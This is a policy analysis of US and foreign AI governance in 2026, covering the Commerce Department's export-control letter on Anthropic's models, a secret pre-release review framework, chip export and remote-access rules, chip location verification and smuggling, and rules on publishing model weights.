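The government's case depends on whether Anthropic "releases" its technology when a model answers a question. A user types a prompt and gets text back, but never sees the model's weights, structure or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this exchange a release is a considerable stretch. It cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely potential access is not one, because it reveals nothing about the underlying technology.

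BIS had also said, in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if the provider doesn't transfer the technology or source code. Those opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent the letter, and companies have relied on them for years. An agency can change how it interprets a rule, but a private letter with no explanation is a poor way to do it.

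In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to technology covered by its rules. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that BIS does not already have this power. That reading seems fair but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could use distillation, which means training its own model on another model's answers. Access to a model would then gradually give away what makes it valuable. Anthropic has itself complained about distillation by DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories, so it would find it awkward to deny the danger.

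One counter-argument is based on how the regulations treat ordinary software. They exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can, with difficulty, partly reconstruct the source code that people write and read. By the same reasoning, the chance of distillation shouldn't make a chatbot's answers a controlled release.

Distillation also takes far more data than most people ever receive. If a foreign laboratory needed a billion tokens of answers, one user receiving 10,000 tokens a day would take about 270 years to collect them. A laboratory with 10,000 such accounts could do it in ten days. This is a good reason to control accounts that work together to collect answers in bulk, but not to require a license for a single Canadian lawyer. Also, the letter was reportedly a response to a flaw in the model's safeguards, whereas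 distillation would have been a concern even if those safeguards had been perfect.

Rozenshtein suggests another theory, which avoids the problem of release. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, including some tools for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 wrote instructions for such a tool, the answer might be controlled technology, and Anthropic would clearly have released it to the user. But the letter named whole models and did not specify which controlled items their answers might help someone build. A control on particular kinds of answers would also be hard to apply to answers a model has not yet given.

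The weights are the easiest part of a model to describe as controlled technology. But for a hosted model, a rule on weights would mostly affect foreign employees who work with them directly. As Rozenshtein notes, some of those employees might be needed to fix the safeguards. The administration had also rescinded an earlier control on weights, so it had no entry on the control list to use.

The government can't easily rely on another law instead. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most American sanctions, covers more kinds of transactions and is already used to limit some cloud services for Russia. But it bars the president from restricting "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers. The department's legal theory looks weak for an order that covered every foreign national. A narrower order, aimed at bulk collection of answers or at requests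 for working attack code, would have been easier to defend.

It would also have been easier to comply with. The R Street Institute points out that people can sign up for these services with little more than an email address and disguise their location with cheap software, and that even if every user were American, they could pass a model's answers to a foreigner. Shutting down a hosted model for everyone takes a few hours, but separating its users by citizenship would require identity checks that the company did not have.

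### The lawsuit and the end of the controls

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a small company that makes drafting software for lawyers, sued the government and asked the court to block the letter immediately. Legion built its products with Fable 5, and its developers, except for its chief executive, were in Canada. Legion argued in its complaint that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

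Three days later, Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. It removed the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The partners were American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for these users, according to the letter as quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The letter did not cover Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the model with weaker safeguards, came back first, but only for users the government had approved.

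On June 30, the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. Legion then dropped its case. Legion's chief executive says in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (Rothrock, 2026) that the government never disclosed its criteria for suspending or restoring the models.

Because Legion withdrew, no court decided whether access to a model can be an export. The government dropped this control but not the legal theory behind it, and it could send a similar letter to another company at any time. A company that sued would face the same difficulty as Legion, because the government can end a case by withdrawing the letter before a judge rules. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual law on court review of federal agencies, although courts can still hear claims that an agency exceeded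 its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a few "trusted partners" and told the government who they were. It had planned to make the model widely available but said the government had asked for a limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the company was working toward general release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report of July 8 that the administration had given the model "the green light", after 12 days of limited release.

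OpenAI described the arrangement as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later releases. Nothing made public suggests that the government used a formal order. Anthropic had a letter that a customer could challenge in court, while OpenAI had received a request, which is easier to refuse in theory but much harder to challenge.

The administration finished its review framework at the start of August. An official confirmed this on August 3 but would not describe the contents. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a nonprofit's lawsuit to get the document, quotes the official as saying that even if things were unclassified, it didn't follow that "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On August 4, the White House went over the framework with a selected group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and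 Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would get the details.

Some of the framework's contents have leaked. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Developers may submit a model for up to 30 days and should do so when it is nearly ready to launch. During that time, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and even the developer's own staff have limited use of it.

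This last provision could be important because it would restrict internal use, at least for a few weeks, and many rules on release ignore internal use. But if the developer waits until a model is almost finished, its employees may already have used the model for months.

In October, the White House and some of the leading companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes it as a voluntary document that charts a path toward self-regulation. Londono thinks it is in many ways a positive step but leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. The administration still did not publish the August framework, and at the end of October the government again refused to disclose it.

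### Voluntary review or licensing?

The administration says companies take part by choice. The June order describes participation as voluntary, no statute requires a developer to submit its model, and no one has pointed to a penalty for staying out. BGR accepted this description and considered a voluntary framework a workable starting point, even if some people disliked the length of the review.

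The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The government now influences which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The June letter showed other companies what might happen if they refused to cooperate. Critics on the right largely agree. The R Street Institute calls the letter the preclearance that the June order had disclaimed. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, calls the system "soft compliance", according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. Ji thinks a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides its model is a security risk.

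Sacks's defense of the letter is some of the critics' best evidence. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw a model, Anthropic refused, and an order followed. Any developer could conclude that refusing an official request may lead to an order. However, the dispute was about a reported flaw in a model already on sale, so it doesn't prove that the government would punish a company merely for skipping the review.

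"De facto licensing" still fairly describes the system for the few companies with the most capable closed models, since they have strong reasons not to release a model over the government's objection. But the system lacks most of what a licensing law normally includes.

| | June export-control letter | August framework, as far as is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Closed, state-of-the-art models that present national security risks |
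| Standard for approval | None published | None published |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | NSA director decides which models are covered; several officials run the review |
| Time limit | No end date | Up to 30 days of government access |
| Appeal | No process in the letter; one lawsuit, which ended without a ruling | None known |

The coverage is vague and narrow. Nolan's source said the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The classified test in the June order measures only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not be covered if it was mediocre at hacking.

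The framework leaves out open-weight models, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported. If the purpose is to catch dangers before release, this is the wrong way round, because the government reviews the releases it could most easily reverse. It got Mythos 5 and Fable 5 taken offline within hours because Anthropic hosted them, but it could not do the same with weights that thousands of people had already downloaded. The exemption does have practical reasons. Washington wants American open models to compete with Chinese ones, and Chinese developers would be unlikely to volunteer for an NSA test anyway.

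There is also no public explanation of what happens if officials still have doubts on the last day of the 30-day limit, or whether a company can go ahead if they say nothing. Several officials share responsibility, so a company may not know whose approval it needs. Staff shortages could also cause delays. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the agencies that must design the tests, has lost a third of its staff under the current administration, according to the Brennan Center.

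Secret criteria also leave room for favoritism. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but excludes the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but secret rules would make it hard to discover. The center accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but it wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

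Foreign governments have had trouble planning as well. In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos, but the export-control letter blocked it days later. Conner lists as an open question whether the August framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. Chatham House argues that shutting out allies and their AI safety institutes weakens the shared evidence that countries would need in a crisis.

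### Secrecy and the companies outside

Smaller developers complain that their largest competitors have seen the rules and they have not. In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy helps entrench the biggest laboratories (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

Open-weight developers avoid the review, which may help them catch up with the leaders. But some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval, and they do not know whether they could submit their own models to get the same benefit.

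Companies that build on other people's models have different worries. Rothrock says that changing models mid-project sets Legion back by weeks. Since June, the company has had to consider moving engineers from its products to backup systems in case another model suddenly becomes unavailable. It can't judge whether that would be prudent or wasteful because it can't read the rules. Rothrock also cites reports that about 100 organizations get early access to covered models. Legion doesn't know whether its competitors are among them or how to apply.

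Some secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its test questions, developers could train models to do well on them, and attackers might learn what officials fear most. Protect Democracy is asking for the framework's text, the list of trusted partners and the legal basis for the system, but not for the test or its thresholds. It also wants the terms of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the administration set up under the same order in July. Publishing an appeal process or a deadline would not help anyone carry out a cyberattack.

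Protect Democracy requested the records on August 7 and sued on September 1. Later that month it narrowed its request, under what The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* calls an agreement with the government. On October 30, the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would withhold every page.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of those records. The framework is seven pages long and dated July 31. In another 28 records, nearly all emails, the government tells AI companies which trusted partners may use a covered model before its release. These are dated from June 25 to September 17, so the government was still approving individual users well after GPT-5.6 came out. The government says the names came from confidential customer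 lists, which suggests that the companies propose customers and officials decide which to clear.

The remaining record, which the government cites as covering its legal authority, is a May draft of an executive order on AI security, with a discussion between government lawyers. An executive order cannot give agencies powers over companies that Congress has not granted, so the draft is unlikely to settle whether the review has a basis in law.

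The government also withheld the framework under an exemption for national security secrets, which applies only to properly classified information. An official had described the framework as unclassified in August, which is hard to reconcile with this exemption unless the framework was classified later. There have been no public reports since early November of a court ruling on these exemptions or a release of the text.

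## Controls on AI chips and rented computing power

In June 2026 the Commerce Department had to argue that answering a prompt could be an export. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects, and sending one abroad is an export in the ordinary sense.

Very few companies can make the chips that developers use to train frontier models. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of Nvidia's, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A government with influence over these firms has a lot of control over who gets the chips. Developers also need thousands of chips in one place. The 10,000 H100s that could train the earlier 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP example model in twelve weeks would draw about 14 megawatts, enough for the local power company to notice. But smugglers can move chips in small batches, since a server with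 eight chips fits in a van.

Chip controls restrict who may have computing power but not what permitted users train. A company in Texas or Paris that lawfully holds its chips can train a model of any size on any data without breaking these rules.

### Which chips need a license

BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, rates chips by total processing performance, or TPP. This is roughly a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The strictest controls begin at a TPP of 4,800, or lower for chips with high performance relative to their area.

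The first broad controls on sales to China, in October 2022, also depended on how fast chips could exchange data. Nvidia responded with versions for China with slower connections. A year later, BIS tightened the technical limits to close such loopholes and kept requiring a license for sales anywhere in China, as *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes.

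The controls depend on the buyer's parent company as well as the destination. Exporters need a license to supply any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran (BIS lists the embargoed countries as Country Group D:5). A Chinese company therefore can't escape the controls by opening a subsidiary in Singapore.

For years the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to sell advanced chips to China with a presumption of denial. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed this policy in January. BIS now reviews exports from the United States to China case by case if the chips have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall within these limits, but Nvidia's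 newer and faster Blackwell chips do not.

To qualify, an exporter must show that the sale won't delay orders from American customers or use up factory capacity that they need. The total performance of a chip model exported to China and Macau also can't exceed 50 percent of what American customers have received since the model went on sale. If Nvidia had shipped 1 million H200s to American customers, it could export up to 500,000, fifty times as many as in the cluster described above. This cap keeps China behind the United States in that chip, but it rises with American sales and doesn't limit what Chinese developers can build.

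A laboratory in the United States with no stake in the sale must test a sample from every shipment before it leaves. The tests should catch an exporter that ships a faster chip under a slower chip's name, but they can't show how the buyer will use the chips.

To control remote use of the chips, BIS relies on know-your-customer checks, which require suppliers to find out who their customers are. The Chinese buyer must explain how it will stop military users and other barred parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also give BIS a list of intended remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent companies are.

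One condition also covers models trained on the chips. If the buyer rents the chips out, neither the buyer nor its customers may transfer the weights of those models to anyone not disclosed in the license application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese start-up from publishing an open-weight model it had trained on rented H200s. It is hard to see how BIS would enforce this inside China.

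The January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China and for chips that reach China from a third country. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Singapore.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

A Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them. BIS had treated rented computing capacity, much like remote software, as outside its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a Malaysian data center could buy Nvidia's best chips and rent them to a laboratory in Beijing without breaking American law. Chinese firms came to dominate this rental market in Southeast Asia, as Garcia Herrero explains in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026).

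The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed this on November 19 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which took effect at once and allows public comment afterward. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). An expert quoted in Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) had never seen another agency write a BIS rule.

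A supplier needs a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The license covers the movement or change of use of a physical chip, although some summaries describe the rule as treating remote access as an export. BIS therefore doesn't have to show that the customer in Beijing received any technology, which makes the rule less vulnerable to the objections that Anthropic's customer raised in June.

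"Knowledge" in export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking questions. Suppliers and data centers must also look for indirect Chinese ownership or control.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Dividing by the H100's rating gives:

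12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The H200 has the same rating as the H100, so the limit is also about 760 chips. For Nvidia's B200, with a TPP of around 36,000, the limit is about 330. These are small clusters by current standards. At half their peak speed, 760 H100s would need about ten months to reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold and more than eight years to reach the American threshold of 10^26. Garcia Herrero calls the limit low and says it covers almost any AI data center.

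Data centers count as one if their operator has linked them to work as a unit. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s at each of five unconnected sites might therefore stay under the limit. The company could still use the chips to answer customers' questions, but training one large model on them would be much harder.

A data center operator can also need a license. Suppose an operator in France buys 5,000 H200s for European customers and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company. This change of use requires a license, even if the operator had nothing to do with the original export. The requirement still applies if the chips are inside a foreign-made server, because BIS's usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content does not apply here.

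BIS reviews these applications case by case. A Chinese company that wanted to buy the same chips for its own data center in France would face a presumption of denial.

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. The exemption covers only this five-country requirement, so an American company's data center in Malaysia would still be subject to the rule on Chinese customers.

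A second exemption covers commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS says they do not pose the same threat to national security. For advanced chips designed by companies in restricted countries, the rule also narrows the ways chip factories can show that a chip is not meant for data centers. Without this change, a Chinese company could design its own AI chip and have a foreign factory make it. Finally, the rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its control on model weights.

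| Transaction | Position under the January and November rules |
|---|---|
| H200s go from the United States to a company in Shanghai | License needed; case-by-case review if the exporter meets the conditions |
| H200s go from Malaysia to a company in Shanghai | License needed; presumption of denial |
| H200s go to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore | License needed; presumption of denial |
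| A French data center rents 1,000 H200s to a Chinese AI company | License needed; case-by-case review |
| A French data center with no linked sites rents out 500 H200s to the same company | Below the limit for rented chips |
| A Malaysian company buys H200s for Malaysian customers | License needed because of the country |

New exports and transfers have needed a license since November 19, 2026. Data centers that were already supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. The rule gives the 90 days to these existing services, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that they were for companies with pending chip sales. Chips already on their way have a separate 30-day period, which ends on December 21, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis*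 (2026). Comments close on January 19.

A data center that misses the February deadline will "face future export restrictions". That threat may not matter much for a year or two to an operator that already has all the chips it needs. Operators that expect to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips have a stronger reason to comply. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable, so an operator might challenge them in court.

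The rule leaves a large gap within the United States. A Chinese company can lawfully build a data center there and use it from abroad because the chips are never exported, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

### What cloud companies know about their customers

An earlier proposal would have covered American data centers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and make foreign resellers do the same. The cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers that trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. The reporting requirement came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The November rule does not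 require companies to tell the government what their foreign customers train.

If it became law, the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control a Chinese company's remote use of chips located in Texas as well as in Malaysia. The bill would mainly expand BIS's powers, and the agency would still have to write the rules. But any cloud company that needed a license to serve some customers would have to find out who those customers were. In December, Nanos and colleagues still listed the bill as pending.

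Such rules depend on what a cloud company can learn about its customers. It knows who opened the account, who pays, how many chips the customer rents and for how long. It can also measure power use and, usually, how much data moves between machines. From this, it can estimate the customer's total compute. For example, 1,000 H100s running at half their peak speed for 90 days perform about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, so a customer is unlikely to have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP with that rental alone.

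It may also be able to guess the type of work. A training run tends to keep all its chips busy for weeks, while the load on a chatbot rises and falls with the number of people using it.

A cloud company usually can't see a customer's code, data or model weights. Large customers often rent whole machines and control all the software on them, and some encrypt their work while it runs. They have good reasons, such as protecting patients' records or trade secrets. The cloud company also can't see what a customer rents from other cloud companies, and it may not know who is really behind a reseller or a newly formed company in Singapore.

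This makes the exemption for recommender systems hard to police. Suppose a Chinese social media company rents 5,000 chips and says it uses them to rank videos. The chips could also train a language model, and the data center's operator might not be able to tell the difference from power readings, because recommender systems need training too. The operator would have to trust the company, ask for access to its software or refuse the business.

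### Checking where a chip is

Chipmakers may not know where their chips end up. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they are exported. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved to the wrong place or that somebody had tampered with it.

The most practical method uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server measures how long this takes. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

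maximum distance = speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometers away. Signals in fiber-optic cable travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, so the realistic limit is about 1,000 kilometers.

Suppose the trusted server is in Singapore, where the chip is supposed to be. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take at least 30 milliseconds, or 45 through fiber. A 10-millisecond reply would rule out Beijing and the rest of mainland China. The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from China, and ordinary network delays could easily hide the difference between a chip in Hanoi and one just across the border.

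A smuggler could disguise the chip's internet address, but that wouldn't shorten the delay. Adding delay would only make the chip look farther away. A smuggler could also put a relay next to the trusted server, but the relay would still have to wait for the chip's signature. To fool the system, the smuggler would need to copy the secret key out of the chip and use it on a machine in Singapore. The system therefore depends on how well the key is protected, and a smuggler with $100 million of chips could afford good engineers to try to extract it.

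Smugglers could also disconnect the chips. BIS would then know that the chips had stopped replying but not where they were. Some honest owners run chips on isolated networks for security, so an investigator would have to follow up each case. Even so, a list of 2,000 unresponsive chips sold to one buyer would be a much better lead than BIS usually has.

Nvidia has objected to building remote controls into its chips, arguing that hackers could also use any backdoor and that foreign customers would stop trusting American products. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which suggests the worry about lost sales is reasonable.

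The security objection is strong against a remote off switch, since a criminal who gained control of one could shut down hospitals or banks. It is much weaker against a location check, which only requires the chip to sign a number and need not give anyone access to its data. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia itself had developed location software based on these delays. But the software is optional, and smugglers would not install it.

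Location checks also do not show who is using a chip. A chip in Malaysia passes whether its user is a Malaysian hospital or a laboratory in Beijing, so the checks could help against smuggling but would not replace the rule on rentals.

Congress had not enacted location checks by early December. On December 3, it was still considering stricter chip controls in its annual defense bill, and lawmakers were seeking President Trump's approval, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

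### How many chips get through

Prosecutors have shown that smuggling happens on a commercial scale. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. They had used false shipping papers to export or try to export the chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting servers to China. The group allegedly set up dummy servers to deceive inspectors. Dummy servers would not pass a location check, because they have no key to sign with.

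Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, that is roughly 750,000 to 1 million chips.

Some of their evidence comes from public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of this gap comes from different recording methods rather than smuggling. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records where the server was made. A Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears in China's figures for imports from Taiwan, but not in Taiwan's figures for exports to China. The category also includes ordinary servers that need no license.

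The prices are stronger evidence. Servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary servers. The January rule doesn't explain these shipments either, because its case-by-case review covers only direct exports from the United States. Nanos and colleagues put this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. The Texas case, one of the largest to end in guilty pleas, involved less than 2 percent of that amount.

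The estimates are uncertain because SemiAnalysis, which sells data on chip supply, keeps many of its sources private, and because an average price can't prove what was inside a particular server. But even if the true figure were half as large, Chinese developers would have received enough smuggled chips for dozens of clusters like the one above.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, he testified that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Newsweek reported that he said Nvidia had complied with the export rules. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. Lawmakers signaled that their investigation would continue.

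The senators were partly interested in Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. Much depends on checks by the seller, which loses a great deal of money if it decides that such a large customer is suspicious.

BIS is also trying to pressure governments by warning, in the November rule, that the United States could impose import restrictions or stricter licensing on countries that tolerate evasion. The threat may work on Malaysia or Singapore, whose economies depend on trade. It would be harder to use against the United States itself, which Nanos and colleagues believe is the largest source of re-exported chips.

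### The effect on Chinese developers

The new rule affected suppliers immediately. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reported that Nvidia had told partners in the region that shipments were temporarily suspended. Some data center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have put loans on hold. Cloud business worth $12.58 billion has been delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI, which cites SemiAnalysis.

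Access was already tightening before the new rule. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported on November 9 that Nvidia had required its overseas cloud partners to reserve at least 51 percent of their chips for non-Chinese customers, and that the black-market price of a rack of its B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million. High prices suggest that the controls make chips scarce in China, even though many get through. The new rule is much stricter than Nvidia's quota. Under the quota, a data center with 10,000 H200s could have rented nearly half of them to Chinese companies, but now it needs a license to rent out more than about 760.

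The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all its overseas Nvidia chips. That would be a serious delay in such a fast-moving field. But Moonshot has an interest in making the rule look harmful, and BIS may approve some licenses.

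Supporters of the controls want this delay because it gives American developers a longer lead and could give governments more time to prepare for dangerous capabilities. Critics reply that scarcity gives Chinese companies a reason to use chips from Huawei and other domestic makers, which would eventually leave the United States with less influence and American companies with fewer customers. China's Commerce Ministry has also threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Both sides could be right, since the controls may work for a few years while also speeding up the growth of a Chinese chip industry that later makes them ineffective.

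SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may move training to China and keep using overseas data centers to answer customers' requests. Their most important training runs would then use smuggled, licensed or Chinese-made chips in data centers that American officials can't inspect, and no foreign cloud company could cut off their access.

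## Rules on releasing and transferring model weights

Chip controls can slow a company that wants to train a powerful model, but they matter much less if the company can get another developer's trained model. A model's abilities can spread in four ways. Its developer can publish the weights or share them privately with a partner, or a thief can copy them. A competitor can also train its own model on the first model's answers, which is called distillation.

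Publication, private transfer and theft all give the recipient a complete working model that is easy to move. If the earlier example model has 400 billion parameters of two bytes each, its weights take up 800 gigabytes. They fit on a portable hard drive and take less than two hours to send over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection. Distillation, by contrast, lets the competitor imitate some of what the original can do without getting a copy of it.

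### Publication in Europe and the United States

The EU AI Act partly exempts open-source models. A provider of a general-purpose model normally has to keep technical documentation for the regulator, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. An open-source provider doesn't have to supply the documentation or the information for other companies, but it still needs the copyright policy and the summary, because releasing the weights does not reveal what data the developer used.

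To qualify, a provider must publish the weights along with information about the model's structure and use. The license must let anyone use, change and share the model, and the provider can't charge for it. Some open-weight models don't qualify because, under the European Commission's guidelines, the license can't bar commercial use or make companies with very many users ask for separate permission.

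The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk. The distilled "student" model described earlier, at 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, could qualify for it, but its teacher, at 3.6 × 10^25, normally could not. Outsiders can learn a lot about a model from its published weights, but publishing them doesn't make the model less dangerous, and the provider can't add safeguards to copies it no longer controls. The provider therefore has to evaluate the model and reduce its risks before release.

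After a model's weights are released, the AI Office's power to take the model off the market is of little use. Law-abiding European companies may stop using the model, but existing copies still work, and a website outside the EU can offer them again.

In the United States, the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026 could require a new risk assessment and a new public report when a developer releases the weights of a model it already hosts. The House text lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a "substantial modification", which can trigger these requirements. The definition is somewhat circular, since a release counts only if it "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write clearer criteria.

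The federal government considered restricting publication once before. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, conducted a study requested in President Biden's 2023 order on AI. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* included the option of restricting the wide availability of weights for certain classes of powerful models, under existing law or new powers. In July 2024 the agency recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. Fortune (2024) reported that it saw no need for restrictions at that point.

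The Trump administration has been more enthusiastic about open models. Its July 2025 AI plan calls for developers to make them freely available worldwide, according to The Jerusalem Post. The administration's August 2026 review framework exempts open-weight models. 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, says they may face review later if their capabilities increase sharply. That review would need to happen before a more capable model's release to be useful.

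Official support also has limits. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) noted in August that open-weight AI was missing from the White House's list of 15 technologies critical to national security.

The US government is less sure what to do about Chinese open-weight models. In 2025 the administration considered letting American companies host them only if the companies guaranteed their security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The Commerce Department also considered adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that American exporters can't supply without a license. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the department had not listed any of them over distillation by mid-October 2026.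 Zhou describes a narrower response of technical defenses, bans on government purchases and support for American competitors.

### China's draft export rules

Most of the leading open-weight models come from China, so Chinese policy matters to people elsewhere. In July 2026, Chinese officials discussed new export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The same month, President Xi Jinping said in a speech that "we must … encourage open source". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, noted that Xi also called for security and control, and concluded that the government had not yet decided how to balance these with openness.

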